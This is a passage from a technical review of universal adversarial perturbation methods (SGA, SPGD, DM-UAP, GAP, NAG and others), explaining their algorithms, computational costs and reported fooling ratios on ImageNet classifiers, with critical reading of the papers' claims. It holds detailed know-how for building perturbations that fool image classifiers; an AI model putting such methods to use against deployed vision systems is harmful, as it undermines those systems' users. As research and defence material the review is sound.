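The same weakness appears when sign steps train a network's weights. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give an example in which sign steps fail to minimise c|a + b| + |a − b|, where c is between 0 and 1, even with the exact gradient. Starting from (1, 1), every sign step raises one value and lowers the other by the same amount, so a + b stays at 2 and the steps never reach the minimum at (0, 0). The example needs a function with a sharp crease, but it shows a limit of SGA, which also ends each update with a sign step. Adding gradients makes their signs more reliable, but the sign step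 still discards their sizes.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a different remedy, error feedback. It multiplies the signs by the average size of the entries and adds whatever the step left out to the next gradient. In the four-value example, the first step would be (−0.215, 0.215, 0.215, 0.215), leaving a remainder of (0.205, −0.115, −0.165, 0.485). After the second step, δ would have moved by about (0.26, −0.26, 0.69, 0.69). Value 2 has temporarily moved the wrong way, but the movement and the new remainder still add up to the sum of the gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for problems without a budget, error feedback converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient steps. But *Sign compression for Muon* (2026) proves that when sign steps are combined with Muon, an optimiser for training networks, for every step size there is a smooth function on which error feedback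 still diverges.

Conflict between images also affects methods without sign steps, such as DeepFool-UAP, which *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes as oscillating for this reason.

### Small batches or large ones

Larger batches reduce the cancelling. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between successive gradients at several batch sizes and found that large batches gave much steadier directions. Larger batches also mean fewer sign steps for the same number of passes. With 20 passes over 10,000 images, batches of 10 give 20,000 steps, while batches of 250 give 800. The fooling ratio, averaged over five networks, first rose with batch size and then fell.

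Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to sharp optima, where the loss drops steeply on all sides. New images or a different network change the loss surface slightly, so a perturbation δ at a sharp optimum may lose most of its effect, while one at a flat optimum keeps it. Small batches supposedly avoid sharp optima because their noisy gradients keep pushing δ away from them.

The SGA paper does not measure how sharp the optima were. Its argument about sharpness comes from research on training network weights. As *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) summarises that research, large-batch training tends to end in sharp minima and to give networks that do worse on new data. The same may be true of a perturbation, but δ has far fewer values than a network has weights, and a tight limit on each.

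The fooling ratio may also have fallen simply because the runs with the largest batches stopped too early, as larger batches meant fewer sign steps. With 20 passes, batches of 5,000 would leave only 40 steps. Running large and small batches for the same number of steps would show whether batch size itself lowers the ratio.

### The algorithm

SGA uses small batches to explore and a large one to decide. Like SPGD, it starts from a pattern of zeros and makes 20 passes over the training images. For each outer batch of 250 images, it does the following:

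1. Make a temporary copy of δ and set a running sum of gradients to zero.
2. Pick a small batch at random from the 250 images and compute the gradient of its average loss, with the temporary copy added to the images.
3. Add this gradient to the running sum. Then move the copy by a sign step and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, M.
5. Discard the copy. Move the real δ by one sign step in the direction of the running sum, and clip it.

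With δ₀ = δ as the starting copy and Sₘ as the small batch at inner step m, the updates are

$$g_m=\frac{1}{|S_m|}\sum_{x_i\in S_m}\nabla_\delta\, l(x_i+\delta_m), \qquad \delta_{m+1}=P\big(\delta_m+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_m)\big)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow P\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{m=0}^{M-1} g_m\Big)\Big)$$

The inner sign steps can cancel each other, as in SPGD, but they change only the temporary copy. The running sum adds each gradient at its full magnitude.

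If the copy stayed at δ, the running sum would be little more than the gradient of a large batch at δ. Because the copy moves, the sum combines gradients taken at many patterns near δ. Averaging gradients over a region is similar to climbing a blurred version of the loss, in which narrow peaks are lower and broad ones remain. The comparison is rough because each inner step climbs the loss of its own small batch rather than moving at random.

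The copy's values can also change a lot. For VGG-16, M is 100 and each inner step moves every value by one brightness level, so a value could cross its whole range, from −10 to 10, and return several times before the real δ moves by one level.

### What an update costs

Liu and colleagues chose the inner settings separately for each network. One gradient for one image is the natural unit of cost:

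| Network | Images per inner step | Inner steps per update | Image gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

SPGD computes 250 image gradients per update on every network. Both methods make 800 updates, so for VGG-16 SGA computes 800,000 image gradients and SPGD computes 200,000. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, SGA therefore uses two to four times as much computation as SPGD.

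Liu and colleagues report in their supplement that SGA took 1 hour 13 minutes on VGG-16, about 2.9 times as long as SPGD, which took 25 minutes. They acknowledge the extra time as a limitation but call it negligible because an attacker has to compute the perturbation only once. The time matters more in adversarial training, which needs new perturbations throughout.

### Whether extra computation explains the gain

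To show that SGA's gain does not come from the additional gradients, Liu and colleagues tested a variant that keeps the temporary copy as the new δ after the inner steps instead of discarding it. This variant computes as many gradients as SGA but never uses their sum. For patterns computed on VGG-16, SGA's fooling ratio, averaged over five networks, was much higher than the variant's. The supplement reports the same result for patterns computed on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. All of these results appear only in charts.

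The test shows that the same gradients produce a less effective perturbation when a sign step follows each small batch. It doesn't rule out that SPGD could benefit from the extra computation. For VGG-16, the variant makes 80,000 sign steps, each of which uses ten images and moves every value by a full brightness level. The perturbation therefore keeps changing, and its final steps depend on only a few images. SPGD with batches of 1,000, or with batches of 250 and four times as many passes, would be a stronger baseline, but the ablations don't include either version.

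Two more tests on VGG-16 varied the inner batch size and the number of inner steps. Among inner batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20 images, 10 gave the highest average fooling ratio. The ratio was also highest when SGA took enough inner steps to use each image in the outer batch four times on average, and further steps lowered it.

One setting in the second test could answer the question more directly. There, SGA uses each image only once on average, so it needs 25 inner steps of ten images, or 250 image gradients, the same as SPGD. A clear lead over SPGD at that setting would show that the arrangement of the gradients matters even when their number is the same. Liu and colleagues comment only on the peak at four.

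SGA's white-box gains over SPGD may come partly from computing more gradients. With four times as many gradients as SPGD, SGA raised the fooling ratio by 4.6 points on VGG-16, 4.5 on VGG-19 and 2.4 on ResNet-152. With twice as many, it raised the ratio by 1.3 points on AlexNet and lowered it by 0.1 on GoogLeNet. The networks and the inner batch sizes differ too, so this trend is only suggestive. The gains in transfer to other networks don't follow the same trend. Perturbations computed on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 gained more than six points on other networks, while those from VGG-19 and ResNet-152 gained about five.

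### How much SGA adds to SPGD

Liu and colleagues' main result for SGA is an average white-box fooling ratio of 95.93% over five networks. They attribute it to their method without qualification, but the values for the five networks are identical to those they report elsewhere for SGA with momentum. Plain SGA averages 95.29%.

They also tested both methods with other additions. Nesterov's method is a form of momentum that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. The logit loss uses the label's raw score instead of its probability. Rows without the logit loss use the clipped cross-entropy loss. Transfer is the average over all 20 pairs of a source network and a different target network.

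| Version | SPGD: white-box | SGA: white-box | SPGD: transfer | SGA: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.76% | 95.29% | 56.09% | 61.96% |
| With momentum | 95.15% | 95.93% | 58.58% | 63.94% |
| With Nesterov's method | 95.25% | 95.81% | 58.67% | 63.99% |
| Plain, logit loss | 92.47% | 93.50% | 57.53% | 61.77% |

Momentum alone raises SPGD from 92.76% to 95.15%, almost as high as plain SGA, without any extra gradients. The four-value example suggests why. Liu and colleagues multiply the running sum of old gradients by a decay factor of 0.9 before adding the new one. After the second batch, the sum is about (0.99, 0.11, 0.35, 0.62), so the second sign step raises all four values. Over both steps, δ moves by (0, 2, 2, 2). Value 1 makes no net progress because the first step moved it the wrong way, but momentum prevents the second batch from cancelling the progress on value 4.

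When both methods use momentum, SGA's white-box advantage falls from 2.5 points to 0.8. An attacker who has the target network's weights therefore gains little from using SGA with 10,000 training images.

The advantage in transfer is larger, 5.9 points without momentum and 5.4 with it. Without momentum, SGA did better than SPGD on all 20 pairs of networks, by 3.4 to 11.2 points. The gain remains when momentum is added, which suggests that SGA does more than keep gradients from cancelling. This would fit Liu and colleagues' idea that the inner steps lead δ to flatter optima, although SGA's extra computation could also contribute.

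SGA has a smaller advantage over SPGD when the perturbation is computed on two networks at once. Liu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16 and tested the result on four other networks. SPGD fooled them on 64.2% of images and SGA on 66.9%. Adding momentum raised these rates to 64.3% and 68.0%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who did not run the sea-lion experiment, reran both methods with 10,000 images in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025). Their averages broadly agree with the original ones. Plain SGA averaged 94.5% in white-box tests, against 91.7% for the other method, and 61.2% in transfer tests, against 56.1%.

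Results for individual networks were less consistent. In the new runs, patterns computed on AlexNet with SPGD transferred slightly better than those computed with SGA, averaging 52.8% against 51.6%. In the original experiment, SGA led on AlexNet by 52.8% to 46.5%. SPGD's average therefore rose between the two studies by about as much as SGA's original lead. Neither study reports the spread over repeated runs, so the average over many pairs of networks is better evidence than the result for any one pair.

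### Changing the network while computing the pattern

SPGD and SGA compute δ against a network with fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that this limits δ, because it can come to rely on weaknesses specific to those weights. Their dynamic maximin method, DM-UAP, computes each update on slightly altered weights and images. The alterations make the clean images easier to classify, which should make the network harder to fool on them.

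As an example with invented numbers, suppose pattern U gives an average loss of 8 on the original network and 1 on a slightly altered one, while pattern V gives 7 and 6. SPGD would select U because it uses only the original network. DM-UAP would select V, which depends less on the exact weights and so has a better chance of fooling a separately trained network.

In symbols, with θ for the original weights and y for the label the original network gives the clean image, the method looks for

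$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\theta_i^*,\,x_i^*+\delta,\,y_i)$$

$$(\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\theta',\,x'}\ l(\theta',x',y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho,\ \ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r$$

The limits ρ and r keep the altered weights and images close to the originals. Storing a separate network for every image would take far too much memory, so DM-UAP uses one altered network per batch of 125 images:

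1. Copy the original weights and take ten small steps that lower the loss on the clean batch.
2. Keep these altered weights and take ten steps on each image that lower its loss further.
3. Add δ to the altered images, compute the gradient of the loss with the altered weights, and update δ with Adam.
4. Clip δ to the budget, discard the altered weights and images, and go on to the next batch.

Each limit starts small and increases by a fixed amount with each pass. By default, ρ reaches 1 and r reaches 32 in the last of 20 passes. Zhang and colleagues call this curriculum learning because δ is optimized under easier conditions before harder ones.

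DM-UAP alters the weights and images without adding δ, so they resist perturbations in general rather than the current one. This is not quite the maximin problem its name suggests, which would minimize the loss over weights and images with δ already added. Leaving δ out keeps the two parts of the problem separate, but it also means that δ isn't necessarily optimized against the weights and images that resist it most.

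DM-UAP takes its altered images from an earlier method and adds the altered weights. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (2022), Li, Yang and colleagues changed each image to lower its loss before updating δ. They reasoned that a universal pattern learned from limited data contains brittle features, and that image-specific changes can destroy these and leave only the more dominant ones. Their method also used Adam and gradually increased the difficulty.

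SGA moves a copy of δ and computes gradients there, leaving the network and images unchanged, whereas DM-UAP alters the network and images and computes gradients at the current δ. SGA then updates δ using the sign of the summed gradients. DM-UAP uses Adam instead, which Zhang and colleagues chose because the altered network changes from batch to batch. Adam includes a form of momentum, which complicates comparisons with plain SGA.

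In the white-box setting, DM-UAP averaged 95.92% with 10,000 images. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat every other method on all five networks, but their table includes plain SGA but omits the version with momentum, which averaged 95.93%. In transfer, DM-UAP reached 64.3%, three points above their own run of plain SGA but only 0.4 points above Liu and colleagues' figure for SGA with momentum.

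In one experiment that included SGA with momentum, Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and averaged the fooling ratio over these two and four other networks. DM-UAP scored 76.9%, plain SGA 74.2% and SGA with momentum 73.9%. More than half of DM-UAP's lead over plain SGA came from AlexNet, one of the two source networks. On the four other networks, its lead averaged 1.9 points.

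The ablations for DM-UAP, all with only 500 training images, suggest that the gains come from altering the weights and images. Altering both gave higher white-box fooling ratios on all five networks than altering neither. The order of the changes also mattered, as alternating single steps on the weights and images did worse than altering neither. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because weights adjusted to altered images may no longer suit real photographs.

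DM-UAP needs more computation than SGA. In each pass, it computes 21 gradients per image (ten for the weights, ten for the image and one for δ), while SGA computes four on VGG-16 and SPGD computes one. The running times differ proportionally less than these counts. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues measured 28 minutes for SPGD, 1 hour 29 minutes for SGA and 2 hours 21 minutes for DM-UAP. SGA processes only ten images at a time, which probably uses a graphics card inefficiently, but it needed about half as much memory as either of the other methods.

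*Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, criticises the whole line of methods, including SPGD and DM-UAP, for clipping δ after each step so that the current image plus δ stays within the valid pixel range. If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, δ can't be negative there for the first image or positive for the second. If δ converges under this rule, it must therefore be zero at that pixel, and with enough images it could be zero almost everywhere.

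The argument is valid for an algorithm that clips in this way, but the published steps of SGA and DM-UAP clip δ only to the budget. Patterns that fool 95% of images also can't have shrunk to almost nothing. Jin and colleagues propose a fixed range for δ, based on the average range that the training images allow, and add random noise to every update. They prove an upper limit on the expected difference between the loss on the training images and the loss on new ones. This gives some theoretical support for using noise, which Liu and colleagues justify by analogy with network training. However, the limit applies only to this difference, which could also be small for a pattern that fools hardly any images.

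## GAP: a network trained to produce the perturbation

DeepFool-UAP, SPGD and SGA adjust the values of δ directly. For GAP, Poursaeed and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the generator, whose output becomes δ. Each training step changes the generator's weights, which changes δ.

### A generator without a discriminator

A generator is a network that outputs an image instead of class scores. The best-known generators belong to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives both these images and real photographs, and outputs the probability that each is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling the two apart and the generator's images harder to distinguish from photographs.

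GAP trains its generator without a discriminator. The training signal comes from the classifier under attack, whose weights stay fixed, so only one network learns, and it minimises a single loss. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss, but it gave worse results. Such a loss favours natural-looking images, whereas in GAP only the perturbation budget limits how unnatural an image can look.

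Weng and colleagues describe generator-based attacks as using GANs and label the classifier D, the usual symbol for a discriminator. This terminology reflects where the idea came from, but GAP's training has more in common with SPGD than with GAN training.

### One training step

Before training, the attacker draws one pattern Z of the same size as an image, with every value chosen at random between 0 and 1. Z then stays the same throughout. With Θ for the generator's weights, each step works as follows:

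1. Feed Z to the generator, which outputs a raw pattern f_Θ(Z).
2. If the raw pattern exceeds the budget, shrink it until it fits. The result is δ.
3. Add δ to the training images and clip them to the valid pixel range.
4. Run the perturbed images through the classifier and compute the loss from its class probabilities.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to Θ and update Θ.

Step 2 uses the formula

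$$\delta=\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|f_\Theta(Z)\|_p}\Big)\,f_\Theta(Z)$$

This shrinks the whole pattern by one factor, even for the ℓ∞ norm, where the other methods clip each value separately. With a budget of 10, the raw pattern (14, −3, −22) becomes about (6.4, −1.4, −10), while clipping would give (10, −3, −10), so one extreme value weakens all the others. But the gradient in step 5 passes through the scaling, so training can correct this by evening out the raw values. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their ℓ∞ patterns spread out to use the full budget at each pixel.

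They tried two generator architectures, both designed to turn one image into another. U-Net compresses its input into smaller and smaller grids, then expands it to full size, with connections that carry detail from the compressing half to the expanding half. The ResNet generator also shrinks and then enlarges its input, but in between it applies a series of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input. The ResNet generator did better in most experiments. For the universal perturbations, they used it under the ℓ∞ budget and U-Net under the ℓ2 budget.

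### Away from one class or towards another

GAP has three losses, all built from the cross-entropy H_j = −log q_j, where q_j is the probability of class j for the perturbed image. The generator's training minimises one of them:

| Aim | Loss |
|---|---|
| Away from the true label c | −log H_c |
| Towards the least likely class ℓ | log H_ℓ |
| Towards a chosen target class t | log H_t |

The least likely class is the one with the lowest probability for the clean image. The first two losses are both for non-targeted attacks, but minimizing them changes the class scores in different directions. Suppose a four-class classifier gives a photograph of a whale the probabilities below. The other rows show the direction of change in the scores that lowers each loss fastest, omitting a common factor from the outer logarithm.

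| | Whale | Shark | Turtle | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Away from "whale" | −0.30 | +0.25 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Towards "teapot" | −0.70 | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.99 |

Moving away from "whale" mostly raises the score of "shark", the closest rival, which is only 1.0 below. Moving towards "teapot" also lowers "shark", and "teapot" has a gap of 4.2 to close. The second loss is harder still for a universal perturbation, because the least likely class varies from image to image. A pattern that makes the network classify most photographs as "shark" would do well on the first loss but badly on the second.

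Poursaeed and colleagues found the two losses competitive. Weng and colleagues later compared them by optimising δ directly, using cross-entropy without the outer logarithm. Moving away from the original label gave an average white-box fooling ratio of 94.2% on three networks, compared with 87.9% for moving towards the least likely class.

That logarithm changes how much each image counts. Under plain cross-entropy, as in SPGD, images that δ already fools dominate the gradient. The outer logarithm divides each image's slope by its cross-entropy. For an image whose true label has 99% probability, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.995, and for an image whose true label has 1% probability, it falls from 0.99 to 0.215. Images that δ doesn't yet fool therefore count more, without any clipping of the loss. In the other two losses, the logarithm makes the attack harder because an image already at 99%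 for the desired class gets the larger slope. These effects depend on taking the logarithm separately for each image. If the code averages the cross-entropy over a batch first, the logarithm only rescales the whole gradient.

### What the generator adds when its input is fixed

Because Z never changes, the trained generator has only one output. The attacker can save that pattern and delete the network. GAP's universal version thus parametrises δ by the generator's weights instead of by separate pixel values.

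Any pattern that the generator can output within the budget is also available to SPGD and SGA, so a generator can't raise the highest possible fooling ratio, but it can change which patterns training finds. Suppose a tiny generator has two weights, w and v, and outputs the pattern (w, w, v). If raising the three pixel values would increase the classifier's loss at rates of 0.04, −0.01 and 0.02, SPGD raises the first and third values and lowers the second. The rate for w is the sum of the first two, 0.03, so training the generator raises both values together. A convolutional generator also shares weights, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. This may favour repeated textures and make δ less sensitive to the peculiarities of a few images. Optimising δ directly with the same loss and images would test this, but Poursaeed and colleagues did not do so.

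*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* suggests that changing the input pattern Z would yield a diverse set of universal perturbations. Training with one fixed Z does not ensure this, so Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG on random inputs.

### Results on ImageNet

GAP's white-box fooling ratios on the 50,000 validation images were as follows, next to the original results for DeepFool-UAP:

| Budget | Network | GAP | DeepFool-UAP |
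|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2,000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| ℓ2, 2,000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| ℓ2, 2,000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| ℓ∞, 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.3% |
| ℓ∞, 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| ℓ∞, 10 | Inception-v3 | 82.7% | – |

GAP did better on the VGG networks under both budgets but nine points worse on ResNet-152. The ℓ2 pattern for VGG-16 has a bird-like shape in its top left corner, which is consistent with an ℓ2 budget because it allows large changes concentrated in one place.

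Later papers often assign GAP's 82.7% on Inception-v3 to the wrong network. Poursaeed and colleagues had no DeepFool-UAP result for Inception-v3, so they printed the one for its predecessor, GoogLeNet, in the same column. Liu and colleagues list GAP's 82.7% under GoogLeNet, and *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020) lists it under ResNet-152. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) lists it correctly under Inception-v3. In Deng and Karam's own run, DeepFool-UAP reached only 55.1% on Inception-v3, which would give GAP a lead of almost 28 points instead of the four that the GoogLeNet figure suggests. That run may have been weak, though, since their DeepFool-UAP result on GoogLeNet was also 9.5 points below the one originally reported.

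The 82.7% also comes from a different loss, based on raw scores. With the usual loss, the ratio on Inception-v3 was 79.2%. Given the comparison by Weng and colleagues, the other ℓ∞ results may understate what the generator could do, because they used the least-likely-class loss.

A pattern can also target several networks at once if the generator minimises a weighted sum of their losses. Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator on both VGG-16 and VGG-19 under the ℓ2 budget. The resulting pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 54.1% of images, compared with 52.2% for the pattern from VGG-16 alone and 49.0% for the one from VGG-19 alone, but its fooling rate on the two source networks was three to five points lower.

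The targeted attacks were against Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. One pattern made the network classify 74.1% of validation images as soccer balls, and others did the same for knots (63.6%) and finches (61.8%). The average over ten randomly chosen classes was lower, at 52.0%. In street-scene segmentation with the same budget, a universal GAP pattern gave 92.1% of pixels the attacker's target label, compared with 91.0% for the earlier method of Metzen and colleagues.

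### A new perturbation for every image

GAP also has an image-dependent version, in which the generator takes the image as input instead of Z. The generator must then run once for every new image. Each run takes about 0.3 milliseconds for an ImageNet image on two Titan Xp graphics cards and requires no further gradients or access to the classifier.

Tailoring helped most against Inception-v3. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the image-dependent version fooled it on 98.3% of images, and its success rate averaged 89.1% over ten target classes, compared with 52.0% for the universal version. But the image-dependent version fooled VGG-16 on only 80.8% of images, compared with 83.7% for the universal pattern. Since a tailored attack could always reuse the universal pattern, the lower figure must be due to the generator or its training.

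Image-dependent generators are not universal attacks by the usual definition, since δ changes with the image, but Weng and colleagues count them as universal because one trained network serves all images. In their white-box tests, these generators averaged 98.95% and direct optimisation of δ averaged 94.2%, both with the same loss, which moves images away from the original label. Because the generators took the image as input, the difference doesn't show that a generator finds better fixed patterns.

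### The generator of Hayes and Danezis

*Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) describes a very similar method, a "universal adversarial network" trained against a fixed classifier, again without a discriminator. Hayes and Danezis note that GAP went online 12 hours before the first version of their paper, and NAG three days after it.

Their generator takes 100 random numbers, drawn anew from a normal distribution, instead of a fixed image-sized pattern. Its early layers expand these numbers into a small grid. Its last layers are fully connected, so every output depends on every input. The final layer turns 1,024 numbers into all 150,528 pixel values and has about 154 million weights. Every perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of 1,024 learned patterns, plus a constant term. Such a layer can treat each pixel separately, unlike GAP's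 shared filters.

The loss compares the original label c, as the classifier predicts it for the clean image, with its strongest rival:

$$\max\Big\{\log q_c-\max_{i\ne c}\log q_i,\ 0\Big\}+\alpha\,\|\delta\|_p$$

For the whale, this lowers the score of "whale" and raises that of "shark" by equal amounts, leaving the other two unchanged. Once another class has the highest score, the first term is zero and the image stops contributing, so no image can dominate as it can under cross-entropy. The second term penalises large perturbations, with α set to 4. Hayes and Danezis also rescale the generator's output, starting at about a tenth of the budget and increasing the size whenever the loss stops falling. If their code recomputes the scaling factor at every step, the rescaling already fixes the norm, so the penalty has no effect on the generator's weights.

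On ImageNet they trained on 40,000 validation images, four times the usual number, and tested on the other 10,000. They report error rates, the share of perturbed images with a wrong label:

| Network | Generator, ℓ∞ | DeepFool-UAP, ℓ∞ | Generator, ℓ2 | DeepFool-UAP, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 84.6% | 82.3% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.1% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 77.1% |

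Hayes and Danezis's method beat DeepFool-UAP by 0.2 to 3.3 points under the ℓ∞ budget, but DeepFool-UAP was ahead on two of the three networks under the ℓ2 budget. Their claim that the method consistently outperforms DeepFool-UAP is therefore true only of the ℓ∞ results.

They also compare their 84.6% on VGG-19 with GAP's 80.1%, but the GAP figure is a fooling ratio, so the two aren't directly comparable. For GAP's image-dependent attack on VGG-16, the error rate was 1.5 points higher than the fooling ratio. The remaining difference is small enough that the extra training images or the different test images could explain it.

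In a more useful test, they fixed the generator's input, as GAP does. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the error rates were 66.1%, 85.9% and 76.0% with a fixed input, and 66.6%, 85.1% and 75.0% with random inputs. Fixing the input therefore doesn't seem to weaken the attack.

Hayes and Danezis also used the generator to test retraining as a defence. In each of 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, they trained a new generator against a VGG-19 classifier, then retrained the classifier on that generator's perturbations. After each retraining, the classifier handled nearly all of the old perturbations correctly, but the new generators' success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last. An earlier attempt to protect a network by retraining it on ten fixed patterns had also failed.

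### A generator aimed at transfer

Hashemi and colleagues kept GAP's ResNet generator and changed the loss so that δ would work better on other networks. They first compared what different networks compute from the same photographs, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. Averaged feature maps from the first layer scored 0.94 between VGG-16 and VGG-19, and 0.57 between VGG-16 and ResNet-152. By the sixth layer, these values had fallen to 0.60 and 0.01. A disturbance of the first layer should therefore carry over better than one of later layers. Their loss is

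$$-\,0.7\,H_c\;-\;0.3\,\log\|A_1(x+\delta)\|_2$$

where A₁ is the average of the first layer's feature maps. The second term, borrowed from *Fast Feature Fool*, rewards strong activity in that layer.

With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, Hashemi and colleagues report white-box fooling ratios of 95.7% on VGG-16, 94.0% on VGG-19 and 90.4% on ResNet-152. The VGG-16 and VGG-19 ratios are 12 and 14 points higher than GAP's. They also report an average of 66.6% for targeted patterns, compared with GAP's 52.0%, but the two averages may be for different networks, since their example patterns are for VGG-16 and GAP's average is for Inception-v3.

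It is less clear that the first-layer term produced these gains. In tuning runs on a separate set of images, cross-entropy alone gave an average fooling ratio of 84.7% over four networks, and the combined loss gave 91.3%. More than four fifths of that improvement came from VGG-19, where the ratio rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. On the other three networks, the term added between 0.3 and 2.3 points. Cross-entropy alone already reached 92.9% on VGG-16, so much of the improvement over GAP on that network probably came from moving away from the true label instead of towards the least likely class. The first-layer term alone fooled the networks on only 7% of images.

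Transfer depended heavily on the source network. The pattern from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of images and VGG-19 on 82.4%, compared with about 70% on each for a GAP pattern that Hashemi and colleagues computed themselves. In the opposite direction, Hashemi and colleagues' VGG-16 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on only 36.3%, while the original DeepFool-UAP pattern fooled it on 63.4%. Similarity between two networks' first layers can't explain why transfer was so much better in one direction, because that similarity is the same in both.

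## NAG: a network that produces many different perturbations

GAP's generator has a fixed input, so it produces a single pattern, like the methods that adjust δ directly. Mopuri and colleagues trained NAG to turn every random vector into a different universal perturbation. They aimed to sample from the set of all patterns that stay within the budget and fool a given classifier. Their definition of this set, taken literally, requires δ to change the label of every image, but in practice changing most labels is enough.

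A single pattern is enough to show that a classifier has a weakness, but we learn little from it about the range of patterns that exploit that weakness. Defences also need many patterns to train on. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) trained a network that cleans images before they reach the classifier. They considered it infeasible to compute more than about 100 patterns with DeepFool-UAP, so they made extra ones by adding up random multiples of those they had. At nearly four hours per pattern, the time reported for GoogLeNet, 100 patterns would take 16 days. A trained NAG generator produces each new pattern in one pass through the network.

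### One training step

The generator's input z is a list of ten random numbers between −1 and 1. Its deconvolution layers expand this list into larger and larger grids, up to the size of an image. The text of *NAG* describes five of these layers, but its layer-by-layer table lists one fully connected layer followed by seven deconvolution layers.

The last operation is 10 × tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −10 to 10. Raw values of 0.5, −2 and 6 become about 4.6, −9.6 and 10. Every output is therefore within the budget, and unlike in GAP, which shrinks the whole pattern, one extreme value doesn't weaken the others. But tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so further training barely changes a pixel value near its limit.

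Each training step uses a batch of 32 or 64 images, depending on the network:

1. Draw one random vector per image and turn each vector into a pattern.
2. Run the clean images through the classifier and record the predicted labels.
3. Add one pattern to each image and run the perturbed images through the classifier.
4. Shuffle the patterns so that no image keeps its own, add them to the clean images, and run this third batch through the classifier.
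5. Compute the two losses described below and update the generator's weights with Adam. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

With three images, the batches might look like this:

| | Whale | Teapot | Turtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean batch | no pattern | no pattern | no pattern |
| Perturbed batch | pattern 1 | pattern 2 | pattern 3 |
| Shuffled batch | pattern 3 | pattern 1 | pattern 2 |

Mopuri and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes over the training images and found that progress stopped after 60 to 70. They used 1,000 held-out images to decide when to stop.

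### The fooling loss

The first loss lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label. If q is the probability that the classifier still gives this label after the pattern is added, the loss is

$$L_f=-\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the label's score is q. For the cross-entropy that SPGD maximises, the slope has size 1 − q, so the two losses give opposite weights to images:

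| Probability left on the original label | NAG's loss | Slope of NAG's loss | Slope of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An image that the pattern already fools, with a probability q of only 10% left on its original label, adds almost nothing to NAG's loss and has little effect on the next update. Most of the gradient comes from images that still keep their labels, so NAG doesn't need the cap that SPGD puts on its loss. A single image that is hard to fool can't dominate the update either. Its loss grows without limit as q approaches 1, but the slope of that loss with respect to the original label's logit never exceeds 1.

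### The diversity loss

The fooling loss does not reward the generator for producing more than one pattern. If one pattern has the lowest average loss, the generator does best by ignoring z and producing that pattern every time. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) call such a generator "degenerate" in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, a follow-up that uses the same two losses.

The second loss compares the classifier's outputs for the same image under two different patterns, one from the perturbed batch and one from the shuffled batch:

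$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n+\delta_n),\ f(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here f gives the class probabilities, B is the number of images in the batch, and n′ is the position from which the shuffled pattern came. The distance d is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no class in common. Suppose pattern 1 makes the classifier 80% sure that a whale is an otter and 20% sure that it is a dome. Other patterns might compare with it as follows:

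| Output under the other pattern | Distance |
|---|---|
| 80% otter, 20% dome | 0 |
| 20% otter, 80% dome | 0.53 |
| 80% jigsaw puzzle, 20% maypole | 1 |

The total loss is L_f + λL_d, with λ = 1 in the main experiments. The minus sign in L_d means that training increases the distances.

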